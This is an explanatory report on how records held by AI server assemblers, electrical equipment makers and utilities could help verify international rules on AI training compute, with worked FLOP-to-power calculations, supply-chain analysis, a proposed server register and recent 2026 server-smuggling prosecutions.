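# Server assemblers, power equipment and grid records as means of verifying AI training

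## What a verifier must establish, and how computing translates into servers and megawatts

Verification of AI training means checking whether a company or a state follows a rule about the computing it uses to make AI models. The verifier could be a domestic regulator, a foreign government or an international body. Most proposals for such rules work through hardware, because a large training run (the computation that produces or substantially changes a model) occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Developers usually rely on other firms to assemble the chips into servers, on equipment makers for transformers and generators, and on a utility for electricity. These firms keep business records that were not designed for verification but could help a verifier because the AI developer does not control them.

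The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and the speed of a chip or data center is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The relevant chips are AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA's data center GPUs or Google's TPUs. They differ greatly in speed, so analysts often count in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

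### What a rule might ask

A cap forbids any single run above a set number of FLOP. A licence lets a developer exceed that number with permission, so the verifier has to match large runs to permits. A pause stops all large runs, and in its strictest form requires owners to switch off their chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them give numbers, and their bans start at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of those four also limit a cluster's speed in FLOP/s, which a verifier could check by counting chips, without knowing what the chips are doing.

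Electricity evidence works best for verifying that a site is switched off, because the verifier only has to check whether the site draws power. It works much less well for verifying a cap on the size of training runs, because ten permitted runs can use as much electricity as one forbidden run ten times the size.

Whatever the rule, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that all computing capacity large enough to break it has to be under some form of control, and they split the work into three tasks:

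- stop known sites from breaking the rule;
- bring newly made chips into monitored sites;
- find existing chips that nobody has declared.

The tasks depend on each other. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, because the hidden stock cannot grow afterwards. But if that search fails, the verifier monitors only the computing that owners chose to show. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to be the first task to fail as thresholds fall, since small sites look like ordinary buildings.

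The search could start from existing data. The research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who think more tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner does not identify the building that houses it. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the institute's public catalogue of AI data centers, put the catalogue's coverage at 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten used an earlier figure of 15 percent.

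*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, an approach for known sites. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the entries, for example by re-running some of the workloads on machines that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run. The verifier must therefore know how many chips the site has, which an independent count of servers or a measurement of energy could help establish. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because several sites can now share one training run.

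### From the chip to the grid

Few companies manufacture the chips and memory in frontier accelerators. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that these accelerators use, while only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. At the manufacturing stage, the chip designer and the manufacturer hold the records of how many chips exist and who bought them first.

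A server assembler combines finished accelerators with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies to make a working machine. The assembler's order and shipping papers can connect particular chips to a customer and a delivery address. An H100 server holds eight accelerators. Newer systems are sold in units closer to a whole rack. NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin NVL72, which Taiwan's large server makers are now producing in volume, contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

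At the data center, the operator installs the racks and connects them through network switches. The operator has the most detailed records of anyone on the path. These include live power readings, which in NVIDIA's power-management system come from a small management chip in each server. But the operator is also the party being checked, so a verifier will want other evidence to compare with those readings.

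Electrical equipment may also provide evidence, since its manufacturers keep records of orders. *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how power typically reaches the racks in an American data center. It arrives at about 13.2 kilovolts for a site under 10 MW, and at 115 to 230 kilovolts for one above 100 MW. It passes through switchgear, which protects and disconnects circuits, and then through transformers that step it down to about 480 volts. Distribution units carry it to the racks, where converters turn it into direct current. An uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries, covers the gap between a grid failure and the start of the backup generators.

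Organizations outside the site also hold records. Local authorities hold permits, and Epoch AI relies heavily on air-quality permits, which list the number and size of a site's diesel generators or gas turbines. The site's substation, where high-voltage lines end, is visible in satellite images. The utility holds the grid connection application, the engineering study, the agreement and the meter data. The regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand across many utilities, may know about a large project long before construction ends. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 Texas law that requires customers above 75 MW to disclose similar connection requests and report their backup generation.

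On-site generation can remove the utility's meter from this chain, but not necessarily the permit, because gas turbines also need one in the United States.

### When a stage of supply is worth watching

A chokepoint is a stage of supply with few suppliers and no quick substitute, where a verifier could demand records or a government could stop deliveries. A useful one must pass four tests. The suppliers must be few enough for a verifier to audit. Their records must be specific to AI, or the verifier will spend its time on false alarms. An authority that supports the rule must have the legal power to obtain those records. Finally, buyers who want to avoid the supplier must find it hard to go elsewhere.

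Chip manufacture does well on the number of suppliers and on substitution. A single firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and nobody else offers packaging like TSMC's at a comparable scale. Electricity does badly on specificity. A steady 10 MW load could be an AI cluster, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it could equally be a smelter, a paper mill, a chip factory, a large hospital campus or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. Owners can also substitute their own generators for grid power. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave legal access out of their analysis. Server assembly passes the test of specificity because a finished AI rack is unmistakable, but how it does on the other tests is less obvious.

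### The central sum

To use any of these records, a verifier has to convert between FLOP, chips and megawatts. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, for example, each chip accounts for about 1.3 kW, including its share of the server's power, and has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

- Power: 100,000 × 1.3 kW = 130 MW
- Peak speed: 100,000 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- Work in 30 days at 40 percent of peak: 9.9 × 10^19 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10^26 FLOP

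*100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), an analysis for the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that AI labs were reaching this 40 percent of peak with 16-bit numbers on trillion-parameter models. The chips lose the rest to waiting for data from other chips, repeating calculations and similar inefficiencies. With less precise 8-bit numbers, the H100's peak doubles and the labs reached up to 35 percent of it, so the same month yields about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

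Running at 130 MW for thirty days uses about 94 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Chen and colleagues cite outside estimates that training GPT-4 took more than 50 GWh, and Patel and Nishball put that run at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP on an older chip, the A100. By these estimates, GPT-4 took over half the energy for about a fifth of the computation, so a verifier who knows the energy used but not the chip can be badly wrong about the FLOP.

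A verifier would normally run the sum backwards, from the electricity supply to the computation:

FLOP = (site power ÷ facility overhead ÷ power per chip) × peak speed per chip × fraction of peak achieved × time

Here "power per chip" includes the chip's share of the servers and networking. Only the site power and the time come from the utility, so the verifier has to learn or guess everything else.

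### Why published figures for one chip differ

Sources give 0.7, 1.0 or 1.3 kW for the same H100, depending on what they include and how they round. The chip alone is rated at 700 watts. Patel and Nishball add about 575 watts for its share of the server's processors, network cards and power supplies, which makes 1,275 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chip's rating by 1.82, which gives nearly the same result. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 1.0 kW, equating 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 MW, which is precise enough for asking what a satellite could spot. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives 1.37 kW, which includes a share of the cooling.

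The assumed power per chip matters a good deal when estimating the number of chips from a site's power draw. A verifier who knows only that the servers draw 130 MW would estimate 100,000 H100s at 1.3 kW per chip, 130,000 at 1.0 kW, and about 186,000 at 0.7 kW.

The utility's meter also measures electricity used outside the servers. Patel and Nishball estimate that storage, network switches and other shared computing equipment add around 10 percent, which brings the example cluster to about 143 MW (they round the total to 150). Cooling and power conversion add facility overhead, for which the standard measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy of the site divided by the energy of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Google reports 1.09 across its large data centers and Meta 1.08, according to Chen and colleagues, while a typical company data center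 has a PUE of 1.5 or 1.6.

Those are annual averages. Cooling uses the most power on hot days, and the grid connection has to cover the hottest of them, so Epoch AI uses a separate "peak" ratio, by default 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. With these ratios, the 100,000 H100s need a site of roughly 170 to 200 MW. Patel and Nishball's figure for the cluster's annual consumption, 1.59 terawatt-hours, equals an average of 181 MW, which is within that range.

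For NVIDIA's GB200 generation, which followed the H100, Epoch AI multiplies three power factors: 1.53 from chip to server, 1.14 from server to all computing equipment, and 1.4 from there to the whole site. The product is 2.44, so about 41 percent of the site's peak power goes to the GPUs.

AI data centers also typically draw less power than their capacity. Epoch AI puts the average draw of those in its catalogue at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Some of the electricity they draw doesn't go to training. In a power budget that NVIDIA presents as representative for a 100 MW site, 20 MW goes to facility overhead, 10 MW is lost in the racks, and another 10 MW is unavailable because of failures, restarts and the saving of intermediate results, which leaves 60 MW for training. A verifier who assumed that a 100 MW connection meant 100 MW of training would considerably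 overstate the amount of training.

### The same sum for a current rack

NVIDIA gives a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack a design power of 227 kW at its highest setting, or about 3.2 kW for each of its 72 GPUs. NVIDIA warns that this planning figure does not predict what a real workload will draw. Its specifications list the rack's peak speed as 288 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,260 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. The table repeats the calculation for 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, before facility overhead. It assumes the H100's 40 and 35 percent of peak speed in every row, though a new system may do better or worse. The middle row uses the chip speeds and the 2.12 kW per chip in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, which already includes some power for cooling.

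| System | Power per chip | Chips, 16-bit | Power, 16-bit | Chips, 8-bit | Power, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.3 kW | 97,500 | 127 MW | 55,700 | 72 MW |
| GB300 NVL72 | 2.1 kW | 38,600 | 82 MW | 22,000 | 47 MW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 3.2 kW | 24,100 | 76 MW | 6,300 | 20 MW |

The 8-bit columns are probably the best basis for planning, because Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. In those columns, a run that took 72 MW of H100s fits into 88 Vera Rubin racks and 20 MW. Much of the gain comes from the number format. A Vera Rubin rack is 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while the H100 was only twice as fast. A rule written in FLOP should therefore specify how to count operations of different precision.

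The rule of thumb of 1 kW per H100-equivalent also fails for Rubin GPUs. Epoch AI defines the unit by 8-bit speed, so one Rubin GPU counts as almost nine H100s. A Rubin cluster that draws 10 MW at the highest setting amounts to about 28,000 H100-equivalents, rather than the 10,000 the rule gives.

Even if a verifier has identified the chip correctly, the number of GPUs per megawatt depends on how the owner runs them. NVIDIA advertises 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100 MW site, but that depends on software that moves unused power between racks, and NVIDIA's worked example of the same density (400 GPUs per megawatt, at a PUE of 1.1) is for inference, the running of finished models. If every rack could draw its full 227 kW, the site would hold about 29,000 GPUs, before any allowance for network switches. Training leaves less unused power to move between racks than inference does, so a training site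 should hold a number between these two. A utility's records cannot establish which chips a site holds or how many. The firms that assembled the racks are a better source for both.

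## Who assembles AI servers and what their records contain

Turning finished chips into racks usually takes more than one company, and each keeps records of its own stage. The industry numbers these stages. *Server Manufacturing Levels*, a glossary by the Taiwanese server maker GIGABYTE, defines level 6 (L6) as a "barebones" server, L10 as a complete server, L11 as a rack and L12 as a cluster of several racks. Firms use the numbers differently. SemiAnalysis, for example, uses L6 for circuit boards with the chips already mounted.

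### From board to rack

Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, describe how assemblers build NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. With the final test added, the work has four steps:

1. Board (L6): a factory mounts two GPUs and one CPU on a circuit board. Wistron and Foxconn are the main suppliers, as they were for Blackwell, the previous generation.
2. Compute tray (L10): two boards go into a flat chassis, together with modules for networking, power and management. Each tray holds four GPUs.
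3. Rack (L11): the assembler slides 18 compute trays and nine trays of switches into a rack and connects the power and liquid cooling. Many firms do this.
4. Test: the assembler runs the machine under load before shipping it.

Rubin GPUs also come in conventional servers with eight GPUs each, but most Blackwell GPUs went into racks.

With Blackwell, many firms bought boards from NVIDIA and built their own trays. In late 2025, Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* described an unofficial account that NVIDIA would instead produce complete Rubin trays itself. These trays probably make up around 90 percent of a server's cost, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025), so NVIDIA's partners would do little except build and test the racks. Wistron responded that it was still handling the work.

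Chu and colleagues' February 2026 account supports a weaker version of this claim. Only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can assemble Rubin trays on automated lines. Smaller makers order trays from these three or build them by hand. Hand assembly is also easier than it was with Blackwell, because the modules now plug together without cables. NVIDIA's chief executive said that the new design and automation had cut assembly time from two hours to five minutes.

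Tray assembly has therefore become more concentrated in practice, but NVIDIA does not seem to have closed it to other firms. Three companies could probably give a verifier a nearly complete list of which Rubin GPUs went into which trays. They could not always say where the trays ended up, because other firms build some of them into racks and sell the racks. For those trays, the verifier would have to match serial numbers between the tray maker's records and the rack seller's.

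### Who designs the machine and who sells it

How much an assembler knows about the final customer depends on how that customer buys its servers. Goldberg's *Bending metal* explains that the largest cloud companies design their own servers, choose almost all of the components and order directly from contract manufacturers, known as original design manufacturers (ODMs). The largest ODMs are Taiwanese and include Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Inventec. Wiwynn, which builds servers for Microsoft and Meta, began as part of Wistron.

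Most other buyers choose from the catalogue of a branded maker, or original equipment manufacturer (OEM), such as Dell, HPE or Lenovo. The brand deals with the customer, but a contract manufacturer may build the servers. The two groups overlap, and Goldberg counts Supermicro among the contract manufacturers even though it sells GPU servers under its own name.

When a cloud company orders servers built to its own design, the contract manufacturer's order book contains that company's name. For servers sold under a brand such as Dell or HPE, the manufacturer's records may list only the brand company as the buyer, so the verifier has to ask that company who the customer was.

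A server tray's parts list may also indicate which company bought it, even if the sales documents don't name the buyer. Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to replace one of the network modules in NVIDIA's Rubin tray with their own.

### Market shares and factories

*Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports figures from the market research firm IDC for April to June 2026. Contract manufacturers selling directly to customers took 53.9 percent of server revenue, down from 60.6 percent a year earlier. Dell had 13.4 percent, Supermicro 6.1, Lenovo 5.1, HPE 3.5 and the Chinese maker IEIT Systems 2.4. The figures cover every kind of server, although machines with GPUs or other accelerators brought in 69 percent of the revenue.

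IDC does not divide the contract manufacturers' share by company. Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, told CNBC in October 2026 that Foxconn had about 40 percent of the AI server market and might reach 45 percent in 2027 and 50 percent within a few years, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). This company estimate overlaps with IDC's shares, because IDC counts a server that a contract manufacturer builds for Dell as a Dell sale. Wistron and Quanta are also very large, with revenue of $26.5 billion and $25.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS. Those figures include products other than AI servers.

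Evertiq's *Server supply chain becomes fragmented* reproduces a 2023 forecast by the research firm TrendForce of where Taiwanese companies would make server boards. TrendForce expected mainland China's share of their capacity to fall from 47 percent in 2022 to 16 percent in 2026, and Taiwan's to fall from 40 to 35 percent. The remaining 49 percent in 2026 would be elsewhere, largely in Thailand, Vietnam and Malaysia.

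Later assembly stages have moved closer to American customers. In mid-2025, The Diplomat's *Taiwan Is Rewiring North America's AI Hardware Chain* described a new Foxconn server plant in Guadalajara and a $1 billion commitment by Quanta in the Mexican state of Nuevo León, with parallel production lines in the United States. Foxconn is also adding plants in Texas and Mexico for NVIDIA's AI servers, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026). A verifier inspecting assembly lines would need access in at least half a dozen countries.

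### Custom chips

NVIDIA's supply chain does not cover the accelerators that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. In April 2026, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) forecast that more than two million AI servers would ship during the year, with GPUs in over 70 percent of them and custom chips in most of the rest. The custom share may be growing, because IDC's category for accelerators other than GPUs more than tripled in a year, to $27.5 billion in the second quarter.

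Many of the companies that assemble NVIDIA racks also assemble servers with custom chips, but their relative importance differs. Foxconn leads in NVIDIA racks, while Inventec and Wiwynn concentrate on custom chips, according to TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* of March 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *How it works* lists Quanta, Inventec and Foxconn as manufacturers for both Google and Amazon, and Wiwynn, Quanta and Celestica for Microsoft. It also reports that Quanta will build up to 6,000 racks for one of Meta's own designs. A verifier that audited these five companies would probably see most of the custom machines that American cloud companies order.

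IEEE ComSoc lists the Chinese companies Inspur, whose server business is now IEIT Systems, and Sugon as manufacturers for the Chinese cloud companies Alibaba and Tencent, alongside Taiwan's Quanta. Records from Taiwanese and American assemblers would therefore cover only part of the servers these cloud companies own.

### What an assembler knows

An assembler can learn about a cluster before building any of it. Supermicro's *Rack Integration* describes a process that starts with the customer's application, a power budget, a bill of materials (the full list of parts) and a rack layout. Supermicro then builds and tests the racks, installs software, measures its performance and delivers the racks to the customer's site. GamesBeat's *Supermicro introduces AI hardware for Nvidia Vera Rubin platforms* reports that, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the company also surveys the customer's facility and sells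 plans for whole sites, with parts lists for sites from 5 MW to 1 GW. Other assemblers may know much less, particularly if they only fill orders for racks.

The table sets out what a verifier could learn from each kind of record.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and board serial numbers | Which accelerators left the factory in which machine | Whether they are still in that machine |
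| Bill of materials | Type and number of accelerators, and so peak speed and design power | How long and how hard the owner will run them |
| Network design | How many accelerators could work together on one run | Whether the owner trains models or only runs finished ones |
| Test logs | That the machine worked on a certain date, and often how much power it drew | What it computes after delivery |
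| Buyer | Who ordered the machine | Who uses it, if the buyer rents it out |
| Delivery address | Where the machine went first | Where it is now, and whether anyone has switched it on |
| Repair returns | That a particular machine was in someone's hands after delivery | The whereabouts of machines that never come back for repair |

The bill of materials is the most useful of these records for a rule written in FLOP, because it sets an upper limit on the computation the servers can do in a given time. The 88 Vera Rubin racks from the earlier example would do about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days at 35 percent of peak speed, and at most 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. An order for them therefore rules out a run of 10^27 FLOP in a month on those machines alone, though it doesn't prove that the buyer will train anything.

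That last condition is important. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that developers can increasingly combine different kinds of chips in one run, so an evader could add older, unregistered hardware to new, tracked hardware and cross a threshold without the regulator noticing. Assembly records that begin in 2027 would not reveal chips sold in 2024 unless assemblers had kept their older records and a verifier could obtain them.

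The compute threshold determines how many orders a verifier has to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A single Vera Rubin rack would reach that in about 26 days, on the same assumptions as before. The proposal would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, and one board with two Rubin GPUs amounts to almost 18. A verifier would therefore have to account for every board, whereas with a threshold of 10^27 FLOP it could concentrate on orders for hundreds of racks.

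Network designs allow a similar calculation. If every switch has k ports and the network has L layers of switches, it can connect at most 2 × (k/2)^L accelerators. Chu and colleagues give an example for Vera Rubin with 72 ports and three layers:

2 × (72/2)^3 = 93,312 GPUs

Splitting each GPU's connection between two parallel networks gives every switch 144 ports at half the speed and raises the limit to 746,496 GPUs. A buyer who orders switches for 90,000 GPUs is planning to connect far more GPUs together than a few racks hold. But large cloud companies often choose switches from other suppliers, so the rack assembler may never see the network design.

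The buyer named in a sales record may not be the company that uses the servers. In its financial report for the quarter ending 26 July, NVIDIA (2026) separates direct customers, which include assemblers and distributors, from the indirect customers that buy through them. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue, but NVIDIA notes that end customers and shipping locations may be different. An assembler's records could identify the next buyer, but if that buyer is a cloud company that rents its machines to an AI developer, only the rental contract identifies the developer. NVIDIA itself has committed $36 billion to renting capacity from cloud companies that buy its systems.

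Delivery dates can also be a poor guide to when servers start running. IDC reports that buyers are securing finished systems further ahead to guard against shortages, and that a lack of power and cooling increasingly delays installation. A delivered rack may therefore sit unused for months.

An assembler depends on the buyer for its income, so it isn't a neutral source. A verifier should compare the serial numbers in the assembler's records with the chip designer's sales records, which the assembler can't alter.

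### How assembly compares with earlier stages

| Stage | Main firms | Entry by a new firm |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip fabrication | TSMC | Extremely hard, and depends on ASML's machines |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Hard at a comparable scale |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Very hard |
| GPU boards | Wistron, Foxconn | Moderately hard |
| Compute trays | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Hard with automation, fairly easy by hand |
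| Racks | Many firms | Fairly easy for small orders |

Rubin has even fewer potential memory suppliers than the table suggests. As of February 2026, Chu and colleagues thought Micron had effectively no chance of becoming one, which left two firms.

Earlier proposals for tracking chips relied on this concentration at the top of the chain. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) counts fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, and suggests that other countries could detect a new one by watching sales of lithography equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) says it would be difficult to build a plant for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. Rack assembly needs no machine comparable to lithography equipment. Someone who already has the boards needs a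 building, a power supply, cooling equipment and trained staff.

Plenty of evidence suggests that assembly spreads easily. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 29 companies that build Vera Rubin systems or supply storage and other equipment for them, and NVIDIA publishes the underlying rack design. TVBS reports that Foxconn is spending $136 million on more AI server capacity in Mexico. That sum would buy only about 800 GPU servers at IDC's average price. Governments are also encouraging the spread. *Foxconn's Young Liu says sovereign AI is turning data center supply chains* (Tu, 2026) reports that Foxconn's chairman said in July 2026 that countries now want the supply chains for AI data centers at home, as well as their data.

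Assembling in large volumes is harder. Tu argues in *Foxconn's AI infrastructure edge goes beyond assembly* (2026) that rapid upgrades demand tighter tolerances and faster delivery, which favours companies that make many of their own parts. Ifeng reports that customers have booked all of Foxconn's capacity for at least the next year and a half, so a buyer that lost its place there could not easily move an order for a thousand racks to another assembler. Ten racks would be much easier to order elsewhere or build by hand.

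An embargo by the large assemblers would therefore delay a frontier developer, perhaps by many months, but it would not stop a patient buyer who could still get boards. A government that wants to block supply should do so at the board stage or earlier, where there are fewer firms and the work cannot be done by hand.

The case for using assembly as a source of information is stronger. A chip plant's records cover wafers and chips that could end up in anyone's machine, while a rack order lists a quantity, a configuration, a buyer and usually an address. But the rack order is not always the first such record. In August 2026, NVIDIA agreed to guarantee leases for about 4.25 GW of computing load at a campus in Ohio that will house its systems for OpenAI. NVIDIA therefore knew the user, the site and the approximate size well over a year before the first building is due to enter service.

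Assemblers' records probably add the most information about buyers that deal with a server brand instead of NVIDIA. These include smaller cloud companies, government programmes and ordinary businesses, where IDC sees demand broadening. Such a buyer could split its order between Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo, and then none of the three would know the size of the whole cluster. A verifier could add up the parts only if all assemblers reported to the same register. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database that would record each chip's serial number, owner, declared use and transfers from manufacture onward. Assemblers would have to add the serial numbers of the trays and racks that contain each chip, so that the verifier could follow whole machines after they leave the factory.

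## Tracking servers from the factory to the data center

A register of AI servers would work much like a register of cars. Each server would have an entry naming whoever is responsible for it, and that person would have to report a sale. The register would be smaller than many countries' car registers, since the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would fill only about 2.5 million servers at eight chips each.

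The enforcement of American export controls is the closest thing to a real-world test of this idea. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and sellers have had to check where their servers go. In 2026, prosecutors in several countries brought cases over servers that allegedly went to China anyway. The details of these cases suggest which parts of a register would work against a determined buyer.

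### How a register would work

A server's entry would pass through five steps:

1. Entry: at the final test, the assembler records the serial numbers of the chips, boards, trays and rack, along with the buyer and the delivery address. It also records a public key for each accelerator, so that an inspector can later identify the chip electronically.
2. Transfer: at each sale, the seller names the new holder and the new holder confirms receipt. Until both have done so, the seller remains responsible. Distributors and leasing companies count as holders too.
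3. Installation: the operator reports the building and the rack position, and the verifier tests electronically that the machine works.
4. Periodic checks: the verifier picks machines from the register and inspects them.
5. Retirement: the holder returns the accelerators to the manufacturer or destroys them in front of a witness, and the verifier closes the entry.

From these entries, the verifier can calculate how many servers each holder should have:

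Expected stock = opening stock + received − transferred − retired

A cloud company that started the year with 2,000 servers, received 500, sold 200 and scrapped 40 should have 2,260 at the end of it. If an inspector can find only 2,100, the company has to explain the other 160.

The entries should track accelerators as well as servers, because a technician may replace a faulty GPU with a new one, and an owner could move good GPUs into an unregistered machine. A chip's retirement needs a witness because an owner could hide working chips by reporting them as broken. If the holder of 100,000 chips could write off 2 percent a year without proof, it could hide 2,000 chips annually and the recorded total would still add up.

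Installation is probably the weakest step. Delivered servers often wait for power, so a warehouse full of them isn't suspicious in itself. A verifier would need a rule for stored servers, such as a 90-day limit after which an inspector may power up and test a sample. This is practical for a server with eight H100s, which draws about 10 kW at full load and much less during a short test. It is harder for a liquid-cooled rack, though the inspector could test one tray at a time.

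### The Supermicro-linked case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to send restricted servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The account below consists entirely of allegations from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The department does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro (2026) has confirmed that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. The company is not a defendant.

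According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang directed executives at an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for the company's own use. Workers assembled many of the servers in the United States, and Supermicro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to the buyer. The buyer had a logistics company repackage them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. To get the orders through Supermicro's internal approval, the defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false documents naming the buyer as the final user.

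The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department says at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. It gives no figure for other periods, though news reports often describe the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

The $510 million would buy roughly 1,800 servers at the price in the EarthMade case, described below, in which prosecutors cite an order of 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. With eight GPUs per server, that is around 14,500 accelerators. If they were all H100s, they could do about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at 40 percent of peak speed. The true number of servers may be lower, since an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" and newer models cost more. The indictment lists the newer B200 as well as the H100 and H200 among the restricted chips, as Freifeld reported in *Super Micro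 contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

The alleged deception of inspectors matters most for a register. Supermicro's compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers had gone to China and the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

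In 2024, after Supermicro's auditor resigned, a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, points out that the alleged scheme was under way at the time. A second internal investigation, completed in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers had known about the scheme, but Supermicro dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies.

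One defendant, Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and its customers. Shao allegedly financed purchases for Megaspeed and used companies he controlled to hide who the orders were for, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). The department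 describes Shao and Chang as fugitives.

### Other cases from 2026

Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, among them an NVIDIA manager and two people from Supermicro. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that a trading firm, Flying Tiger Tech, got onto Supermicro's list of approved buyers, then ordered 130 servers through a distributor and declared that it would install them in Taiwan. Prosecutors say that 74 of the servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 are still in Taiwan after a failed attempt to send them, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors call the NVIDIA manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the GPUs, and accuse some defendants of creating fake websites and false information.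 Re-exporting chips to China is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, as Zafar noted in *Super Micro Insists Cooperation as Taiwan Authorities Storm Offices* (2026).

The American case involves a much smaller seller, the California computer reseller EarthMade. Federal agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, in October 2026. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports the allegation that Lui and others sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using documents that named acceptable users and destinations. EarthMade allegedly received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months.

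Singapore and Malaysia have also opened cases. By mid-November, Singapore had charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain NVIDIA chips, and Malaysia was investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported AI hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* adds that Megaspeed announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. Because replicas were allegedly used in the Supermicro-linked case, the value of such an audit depends on who carries it out and how they test the machines.

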